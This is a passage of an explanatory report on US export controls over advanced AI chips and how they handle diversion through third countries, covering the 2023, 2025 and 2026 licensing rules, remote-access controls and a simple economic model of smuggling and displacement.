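# Export Controls, the Diversion of AI Chips Through Third Countries, and the Incentive to Build Domestic Substitutes

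## How chip export controls work, and what diversion and indigenisation mean

An export control is a law that bars companies from selling certain goods abroad unless the government grants a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep its most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, and the machinery for making them, out of China. Most other countries can still buy the chips, so an American company can lawfully sell a server containing them in Malaysia, and someone can then ship it to Shenzhen. Officials call it diversion when someone moves a controlled chip to a forbidden place or user after a sale that looked lawful. One remedy is to require licences for sales to Malaysia and any other third country (one that is neither the exporter nor the target of the control) through which chips are diverted. Critics worry that this remedy would encourage indigenisation,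 in which a state replaces imported technology with its own. They argue that a government that cannot count on American chips will pay to develop its own or turn to America's rivals.

### The chips and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add large grids of numbers, running thousands of operations at once. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training passes data through the model repeatedly, adjusting the numbers a little each time. Running the finished model, or inference, uses the same arithmetic to answer each request. The processor has to fetch the model's numbers quickly, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. An AI server is a heavy box that holds several such chips, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling. Data centres wire hundreds or thousands of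 servers together.

The number of chips diverted matters because training a leading AI model takes thousands of them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, while ten thousand would need about a month. According to Ansari, the training compute of the most advanced systems also doubles roughly every six months, so a company that wants to keep training leading models needs more and more chips. A smuggler with a few dozen chips can supply a university laboratory, but not a company like that.

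American officials had this in mind in 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), they had been following research on "scaling laws", the observed tendency of larger training runs to produce more capable models. Inference also takes chips, and more users require more of them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its paid service, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers.

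Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each costs over $100 million. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro in the United States and Foxconn in Taiwan assemble the chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies directly or through distributors and resellers.

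Export controls are feasible because a handful of companies in a few friendly countries can decide whether an advanced chip gets made at all. But many more companies handle the chips after that, and once a server has passed through a distributor and then a reseller, Nvidia may know the final customer only from paperwork that someone else filled in.

China has its own AI chip supply chain, but it has gaps. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, the partly state-owned Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) fabricates them, and ChangXin Memory Technologies is the leading Chinese firm trying to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale.

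### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which it publishes as the Export Administration Regulations. Its authority covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new party within a foreign country. Whether any of these needs a licence generally depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

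Suppose TSMC fabricates an H100 in Taiwan, a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server, and a company in Malaysia buys the server. The chip may never have entered the United States, but BIS still has jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software and American machines, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

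Many foreign-made items that fall under US law can move freely without a licence. BIS (2022) created a version of the rule for advanced computing that applied if someone had "knowledge" that a chip was going to China, or into a computer bound for China. In these regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out can't use ignorance as a defence. BIS later extended the rule worldwide, and it still applies worldwide.

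Until 19 November 2026, selling the Malaysian server to a Malaysian-owned company needed no licence in practice, but what the buyer does with it next can require one. Shipping it to Shenzhen is a re-export and needs a licence. Handing it to a Chinese company's subsidiary within Malaysia is an in-country transfer and also needs one, because since 17 November 2023 BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May that this requirement had not lapsed in 2025, and CM Trade Law (2026), a legal blog, explained this to exporters who thought it had.

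Violations are harder to detect than to forbid. BIS officers can visit a buyer to check that the goods are where they should be, but only if the host government lets them. Under the policy described in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), if a host government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS puts the buyer on a list of unverified parties. After a further 60-day process, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. This gives companies a reason to press their governments to cooperate, but it does not help BIS locate a missing server. Ansari argues that export controls depend on the ability to verify end use after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide either ability.

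### Measuring computing power

Regulators need a number to decide which chips to control. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across levels of precision. The H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but the numbers are twice as long, so its score is the same.

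Estimates of how much computing power a country or company holds have to combine chips of several generations. Analysts therefore convert the total into H100-equivalents (H100e), counting a chip with twice the H100's power as two. Legal thresholds can be converted the same way. The rule that BIS brought into force in November 2026 applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight.

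Both measures count peak arithmetic and leave out memory, which is a weakness. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which often matters more than raw speed for inference. BIS evidently saw the problem, because when it eased sales of H200-class chips to China, it capped memory bandwidth (at 6,500 gigabytes a second) as well as TPP. A Chinese chip that matches an H100 in peak arithmetic may also do less useful work if its software or its links to other chips are worse, so an H100-equivalent is best read as a measure of potential performance.

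### The controls on China since October 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and a range of goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also required licences for supplies to Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, which it defined as logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more, and it restricted Americans from helping such factories. BIS cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and surveillance, and wrote that an ability to produce these chips "indigenously within China" would itself run against American interests. Japan and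 the Netherlands soon adopted similar limits on chipmaking tools. BIS reinforced the controls in October 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Then policy on finished chips loosened. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, as the law firm Pillsbury reports, and in January 2026 BIS began to review such sales case by case.

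### Four ways to get computing power

A Chinese company can obtain computing power in four ways, and US law treats each differently. News reports often blur these differences by speaking of China "getting" American chips.

A Chinese buyer can lawfully buy chips from the American supplier. For years these were weaker models that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits, and according to AI Frontiers, China reportedly imported around a million of them in 2024. The licensed route now covers chips with a TPP under 21,000, about 1.3 H100-equivalents. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. For instance, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the seller's shipments of it to American customers. The easing applies only to exports from the United States. An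 H200 shipped from California to Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while one re-exported from Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

One way to obtain chips is physical diversion, in which the hardware itself goes to China, or to a Chinese company elsewhere, based on false or outdated information about who the buyer is. US prosecutors have alleged schemes that used Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as real or pretended destinations.

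A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Chinese companies train models this way in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The law was slow to address this because BIS controls the movement of goods, and renting chips in a data centre doesn't move any. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy the chips, but it could often rent identical ones from a Malaysian owner. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), now requires licences for large-scale rentals of this kind. How much of the earlier renting was lawful is still disputed, and Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions on this point as contestable. In any case, not all remote access should be counted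 as smuggling.

The last possibility is domestic production. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well beyond the limit the 2022 rules were meant to enforce. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC made it without EUV machines by using older lithography equipment and splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. Making such chips in large numbers is harder. In mid-2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips that year.

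Diversion and domestic production overlap more than they seem to. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC until 2024, and that in mid-2025 most of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's AI processors was still foreign, either bought or smuggled. A Huawei Ascend processor may therefore contain a Taiwanese chip and Korean memory. Counting Ascend processors as a measure of Chinese self-sufficiency will overstate it, perhaps by a lot.

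These distinctions matter for policy because a company that loses one source can try another. Under a destination-based licence requirement, chips bound for a named country need a licence whoever the buyer is. Such a requirement might stop a shipment through Malaysia, but the same chips could then go through a country without the requirement, or the Chinese customer could rent computing power instead. Licences for third countries may therefore reduce diversion, or they may mostly move it elsewhere.

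The other question is whether broad restrictions create domestic substitutes by making American supply scarce or unreliable. They do if China, or a third country subject to licensing, ends up with more non-American chips than it would have had if Washington had kept selling. Growth in Chinese chip output since 2022 cannot settle this alone. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that Xi Jinping's drive for technological self-reliance predates them and would have gone ahead regardless. Scarcity also makes a Chinese substitute worth building, but Washington restricts the chipmaking tools needed to build it.

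## The rules requiring licences for third countries, 2023 to 2026

American officials have tried three times to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China through third countries by requiring licences for sales to those countries. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement to countries already on US lists of concern. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered nearly the whole world and capped the number of chips most countries could receive, but the next administration never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS required licences for five more countries and, separately, for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

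To compare these rules, suppose a Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 5,000 H100s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so the order totals about 79 million TPP.

### October 2023: licences for countries already on a list

At first the controls on advanced chips covered only China and Macau. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries. The requirement covered exports to any country in BIS's country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) or D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China), unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, which hold friendlier countries.

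According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the added countries had a heightened risk of diversion to China, which the rule was meant to prevent. One was the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for countries outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A locally owned company in Abu Dhabi could therefore expect to get its chips once BIS had reviewed the order.

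This design was flawed because BIS borrowed lists it kept for other purposes. It puts countries in D:4 over missile concerns, which have little to do with how many server distributors or data centres a country has. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil all fell outside the new requirement. The Malaysian company could have bought its 5,000 H100s without a licence. A smuggler with a Malaysian shell company could have done the same, as long as the seller did not know where the chips were going.

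The same rule introduced the requirement for a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) that BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training AI models. However, the rule did not restrict them from renting servers there.

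The worry that controls would help foreign competitors also appeared early, in comments on BIS's 2022 rules. BIS received 43 comments on the parts that dealt with advanced computing. One commenter expected companies that didn't understand the rules to "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

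BIS conceded less on timing. Some companies had asked for a longer delay before new controls took effect, but BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It replaced the 2023 country list with a worldwide licence requirement, but eased it depending on where the buyer was.

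The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, made up the top tier, where locally based companies could get chips more or less without limit. China and the other D:5 countries, along with Macau, made up the bottom tier, where BIS would refuse applications. The middle tier held all other countries, including the five that BIS singled out in 2026, but also India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

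Each country in the middle tier had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would have presumed approval for licence applications until a country reached its cap, then rejected any more. India and Malta had the same cap, but a government could have doubled its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The Malaysian company's order would have used a tenth of Malaysia's three-year allocation.

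An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and outside the cap. BIS had universities and hospitals in mind, but someone willing to register several shell companies could have placed an order of that size through each one.

BIS also offered a trusted status to data-centre operators that met its security standards. An operator headquartered in a top-tier country could qualify once and then build in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a narrower status, country by country, which would have let it acquire about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. This was more than six times the national cap of 50,000, which dominated the news coverage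 but applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted.

The cap was still generous if the aim was to stop diversion. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about six days. If one country's whole allocation had been diverted to China, it would have supplied enough chips for a serious training cluster. The cap limited the losses through any one country, but BIS still had to screen buyers to keep them well below that limit.

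The rule also drew protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia called it overreach that would weaken American leadership. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle tier would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. The European Commission objected that the rule placed EU member states in different tiers, and said the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The companies had sales at stake, and nobody could yet point to a country that had switched suppliers because of the rule. But the concern about supply had substance, because a government planning a ten-year national data-centre programme would have had to consider what would happen when it reached the cap, and the rule fixed allocations only until 2027.

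On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. BIS's main reasons were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The replacement did not arrive until November 2026. Until then, the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and companies could not be sure which of the older requirements it had absorbed still applied. BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers resolved part of this uncertainty.

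Officials were apparently considering a narrower rule in mid-2025, when the law firm Baker Botts wrote of reports that the administration was drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand after a surge in chip shipments and data-centre investment there. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for re-exports of American AI chips that July, but no American rule followed that year. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (Reuters, 2026), the delay allowed billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

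In 2023, BIS worried that six months' notice could lead to stockpiling. That concern is stronger here, because buyers who followed the news in mid-2025 had well over a year to buy chips in Malaysia or Thailand before a licence requirement arrived. The long notice will also make the requirement's effect harder to measure, since a fall in shipments after November 2026 could partly reflect purchases brought forward.

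### November 2026: licences for five more countries

BIS released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without first giving notice and inviting comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

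The rule seems to have been issued in some haste. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that it came out on the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

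The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on AI models. It restores the 2023 requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip to one of these five countries, or transfers one within it, now needs a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

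This part of the rule requires no licence if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files reports with BIS. The Malaysian company must therefore apply for a licence for its 5,000 H100s, while an American cloud company could install the same chips next door without applying. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt and local and other foreign operators are not.

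BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can inspect their records and prosecutors can bring them to court. That is a reasonable basis for treating them differently, but the test is much less selective than the one in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. This part of the 2026 rule requires only that an operator have an American parent, while under the 2025 rule an American operator would have had to meet security standards and limit how much of its computing power it placed in any one country.

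Before November 2026, a Malaysian shell company with a hidden Chinese owner had to fool only its supplier, who decided from the paperwork whether a licence was necessary. Under the new requirement, the supplier needs a licence even if the buyer really is Malaysian, so BIS sees the order in advance and can check the buyer against intelligence that a distributor doesn't have. The buyer can still lie in the application. It can also try to pass as the subsidiary of an American company, and BIS would then depend on the seller's reports to detect this.

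BIS also put pressure on governments by announcing that it would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. The possible consequences it listed were restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in the US export-control system, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved. The import restrictions are the most striking because they could hurt industries unrelated to chips. In the rule's summary, BIS doesn't define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that passed strict laws but lacked the inspectors to enforce them would have to guess how Washington would see that.

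### The control on rented computing power

The five-country requirement would not have stopped most renting of chips to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company could get its licence, install the chips where it had promised, and rent them to a Chinese AI company. BIS had helped make this possible. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

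The new rule works around that position without changing most of it. BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but it now does so through an end-use control, which depends on what the chips are for. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant" volume of computing power. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement, so this control also covers an American cloud company in Malaysia that serves large Chinese customers.

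BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. The Malaysian company can rent 700 of its 5,000 H100s to Chinese companies and stay below the limit, but the control applies if it rents them 800.

A Chinese company with 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. At that rate, 760 chips could do the same training in about five months. The threshold therefore prevents a company from training leading models quickly or serving very large numbers of users from one place, but a company with an efficient method and enough time could still train a respectable model below it.

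BIS counts "linked data centers" together to prevent an owner from staying below the threshold by, for example, splitting 3,000 chips among four buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that linked centres are sites networked so that they can pool their chips, divide up the work and keep copies of the same data, in effect operating as one. The rule seems less effective against a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of several unrelated owners. The control is likely to hinder training more than inference. Training one model across such scattered sites would be slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference is much easier to divide, since one site can answer a user's request without the others.

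The control also applies to chips that are already installed. If the Malaysian company bought its H100s to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, that change of use would require a licence, even though no chip had moved. The company would need the licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Companies also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product. US export law normally doesn't cover a foreign-made product with a small enough share of controlled American content, but BIS has ruled out that exception here.

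The wording covers direct and indirect access, and access "to or for" a Chinese company. A rule limited to logins from China would not cover companies that send staff abroad to use rented chips. According to Baker Botts, engineers from one Chinese company reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, used data centres with American chips to develop models there, and planned to take the results home.

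BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies with Chinese parents, such as Garekar's example of TikTok's local operations. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. Nobody can tell which a server is doing from the outside, so someone has to inspect the customer's workloads or trust the customer's account of them.

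Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. BIS reviews the applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, as it has done since January 2026 for direct sales of H200-class chips from the United States to China. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which presumably means it will have trouble buying more chips. That is a greater threat to a company that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

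BIS may lack the authority to go this far without new legislation. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend the export-control law to remote access, on the ground that controls on physical goods did not cover it. The House has passed the bill, according to Tang. BIS's authority to attach end-use conditions to new shipments is fairly secure, since it has long done so with other goods. The argument that renting out a chip that stays in its rack counts as a transfer seems weaker, and an operator with a lot of revenue at risk might well contest that interpretation.

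### Countries, customers and caps

| Rule | What needs a licence | Role of quantity | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chips for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau anywhere | None | Countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Chips for nearly every country | Cap of about 50,000 H100s per middle-tier country | Top-tier countries, small orders, trusted operators |
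| November 2026, five countries | Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | No national cap | Companies with US headquarters, subject to reports |
| November 2026, data centres | Chips for data centres anywhere that serve D:5 or Macau companies | Applies above about 760 H100s | Commercial recommender systems |

A licence requirement for a whole country is easy to apply because the seller needs to know only where the chips are going. The seller also cannot avoid the requirement by failing to ask who owns the buyer. But the requirement burdens every honest buyer in the country, and a dishonest buyer can move to a country without one. BIS can then add that country, but only after it notices that buyers have moved there.

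A control on particular customers has nearly the opposite strengths. It applies to a Chinese company whether it operates in Malaysia, Kazakhstan or Portugal, and it doesn't affect a hospital in Jakarta. But it works only if the seller or the data centre finds out who the customer is. BIS now requires "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership, though a chain of shell companies can defeat these checks. It therefore makes sense for the 2026 rule to combine the two approaches. The five-country requirement helps BIS catch buyers who hide their identity, while the data-centre control applies to customers who disclose theirs.

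The choice between a cap and case-by-case review depends on how much BIS trusts its own judgement of buyers. A cap limits the loss even when BIS approves the wrong applicants, and it gives everyone a number to plan around. But the number is arbitrary, and BIS would have had to count licensed imports accurately for every country in the middle tier. Case-by-case review lets BIS decide based on the buyer rather than the size of the order. However, applicants can't know the decision in advance, and its quality depends on how many officials BIS has and how much they know. A Malaysian operator might reasonably prefer the cap that its government would have disliked in 2025, because an operator with trusted status could have ordered hundreds of thousands of chips under it.

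The AI Diffusion Rule would also have given well over a hundred countries a mild incentive to look for other suppliers. The 2026 rule gives five countries a stronger one, because their companies need a licence to buy chips that American competitors operating in the same country can buy without one. It also gives Chinese companies that rent chips abroad a reason to want more chips in China.

### Why these five countries

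BIS gave the risk of diversion as its only reason for all five countries. It called this risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. These are different standards, since a risk can be above average and still tolerable, and BIS gave no figure for either. The press release does not mention the five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the rule contains no country-by-country account of the evidence and no estimate of how much diversion the licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

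Other sources help explain some of the choices. According to Tang, Singapore has confirmed that it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia was also investigating. American prosecutors had already alleged schemes involving Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, and officials had reportedly been drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand since mid-2025.

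Indonesia and Brazil are harder to explain from the public record. BIS may have had intelligence about shipments through them, or it may have expected smugglers to move there once shipping through Malaysia became difficult. BIS named only the general risk, so outsiders cannot tell which reason it had. A requirement based on past diversion should be supported by actual cases, while a preventive one could apply just as well to other countries with growing data-centre industries and no licence requirement, such as India.

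In the summary, BIS explains how it can add a country to the list but not what a country would have to do to be removed. Malaysia had already required its own permits for 16 months when BIS added it.

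## Theory: when licensing third countries reduces diversion, and when denial builds a rival industry

A shortage of AI chips in China makes smuggling profitable and also gives Chinese chipmakers customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) describes both effects and argues that restricting one part of the supply chain puts pressure on the others. In the short term, buyers without access smuggle chips, rent them or use larger numbers of weaker ones. In the longer term, they have more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement.

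### The smuggler's profit condition

Consider a smuggler who buys H100s in Malaysia at the ordinary price and sells them in Shenzhen. For each chip, let

- *m* be the premium, the amount by which the Chinese price exceeds the ordinary one
- *c* be the added cost of the route, such as shell companies, brokers and false paperwork
- *p* be the chance of detection
- *L* be the loss if detected, including the chip, the sale and any penalty.

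Smuggling pays when

*m* > *c* + *pL*

The right-hand side is the full cost of the route, including risk. Some rough figures are available for the other terms. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Its table of alleged cases implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the premium would be $12,500 to $25,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 25 per cent of diversion comes to light, an estimate that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the added cost is $2,500 a chip (an invented figure), the loss that would make smuggling unprofitable is

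(12,500 − 2,500) ÷ 0.25 = $40,000 at the lower premium

(25,000 − 2,500) ÷ 0.25 = $90,000 at the higher one

A smuggler whose chip is confiscated loses its resale price, which is $37,500 at the lower premium and $50,000 at the higher one. Confiscation alone would almost deter smuggling at the lower premium but would be far from enough at the higher one. To deter smuggling at the higher premium, the government would have to add $40,000 in penalties per chip or raise the detection rate to 45 per cent.

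The true deterrent is probably weaker than this. Epoch AI's 25 per cent includes schemes that journalists or prosecutors uncover too late for the chips to be confiscated. The smuggler then faces only the penalties a court can impose, and many of the people involved are out of reach. A dealer in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law by selling the chips, and the owner of a Malaysian shell company can abandon it.

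A licence requirement raises the cost of a route and the chance of detection, but it does not reduce the premium. The premium depends mostly on how much better American chips are than the alternatives. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points to American chips' higher performance, larger supply and more mature software. CNAS had hardware data for 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China, and only two of them had used Chinese chips for training. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that fast-growing demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. In this model, demand would have that effect by keeping the premium high.

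Policy can also change the premium smugglers charge. When the United States restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025, it increased the incentive to smuggle. A legal alternative reduces that incentive. If the US and Chinese governments both let licensed H200s through, nobody will pay a smuggler much more for one than the licensed price plus the 25 per cent US fee. Cheap chip rental abroad also limits what a smuggler can charge.

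### Displacement

Smugglers usually pick the cheapest route, so a licence requirement for one country reduces diversion only until they switch to the next cheapest. This movement of illicit trade to a less controlled country is called displacement. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the premium is $15,000 a chip, a detected smuggler loses $40,000, and a licence requirement adds $3,000 to the cost of any route and 20 percentage points to the chance of detection.

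| Country | Cost of route without licences | Cost of route with licences |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 + 10% × 40,000 = $6,000 | 5,000 + 30% × 40,000 = $17,000 |
| B | 4,000 + 10% × 40,000 = $8,000 | 7,000 + 30% × 40,000 = $19,000 |
| C | 8,000 + 15% × 40,000 = $14,000 | 11,000 + 35% × 40,000 = $25,000 |

If A and B are the only routes, all the smuggling goes through A, for a profit of $9,000 a chip. If Washington requires licences for A, the smugglers move to B and still make $7,000 a chip. An official who looked only at A would see the smuggling stop and call the requirement a success. The requirement raises the cost of using A by $11,000 a chip, but it raises the smugglers' cost by only $2,000, the difference between the two routes. If Washington then requires licences for B too, neither route is profitable and smuggling ends.

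While C is available, smuggling moves there, but earns only $1,000 a chip. Requiring licences for C too would stop it, because the cheapest remaining route, through A, costs more than the premium. The benefit of each requirement therefore depends on which others are in place. Adding equally strict requirements for A, B and C in turn raises the smugglers' lowest cost by $2,000, $6,000 and $3,000.

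But the premium won't stay at $15,000, because Chinese buyers bid more for the remaining chips as fewer arrive. At a premium of $18,000, smuggling through A with a false licence application becomes profitable again. The more realistic outcome is that smuggling continues, but fewer chips reach China and they sell at a higher price.

Real smugglers can't switch countries this easily, because they need contacts, warehouses and believable customers, and large orders attract attention. According to Epoch AI, one broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Ten thousand chips would also look much stranger in a country with no large data centres than in Malaysia. Each route probably gets harder to use as traffic on it grows, so displacement will be partial, and Washington gains most from covering the countries where large orders look normal.

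The AI Diffusion Rule addressed the displacement of smuggling from one country to another by covering nearly every country at once. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* interprets the rule's caps as an admission that enforcement has practical limits. BIS would have reduced the worldwide surplus of chips available to smugglers instead of policing every point in the supply chain. The November 2026 rule covers only named countries, so smugglers can switch to the next cheapest route through a country it doesn't name.

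### The limits of inspection

In the example so far, a licence requirement always raises the chance of detection. This assumption may not hold if the same staff have to review many more applications.

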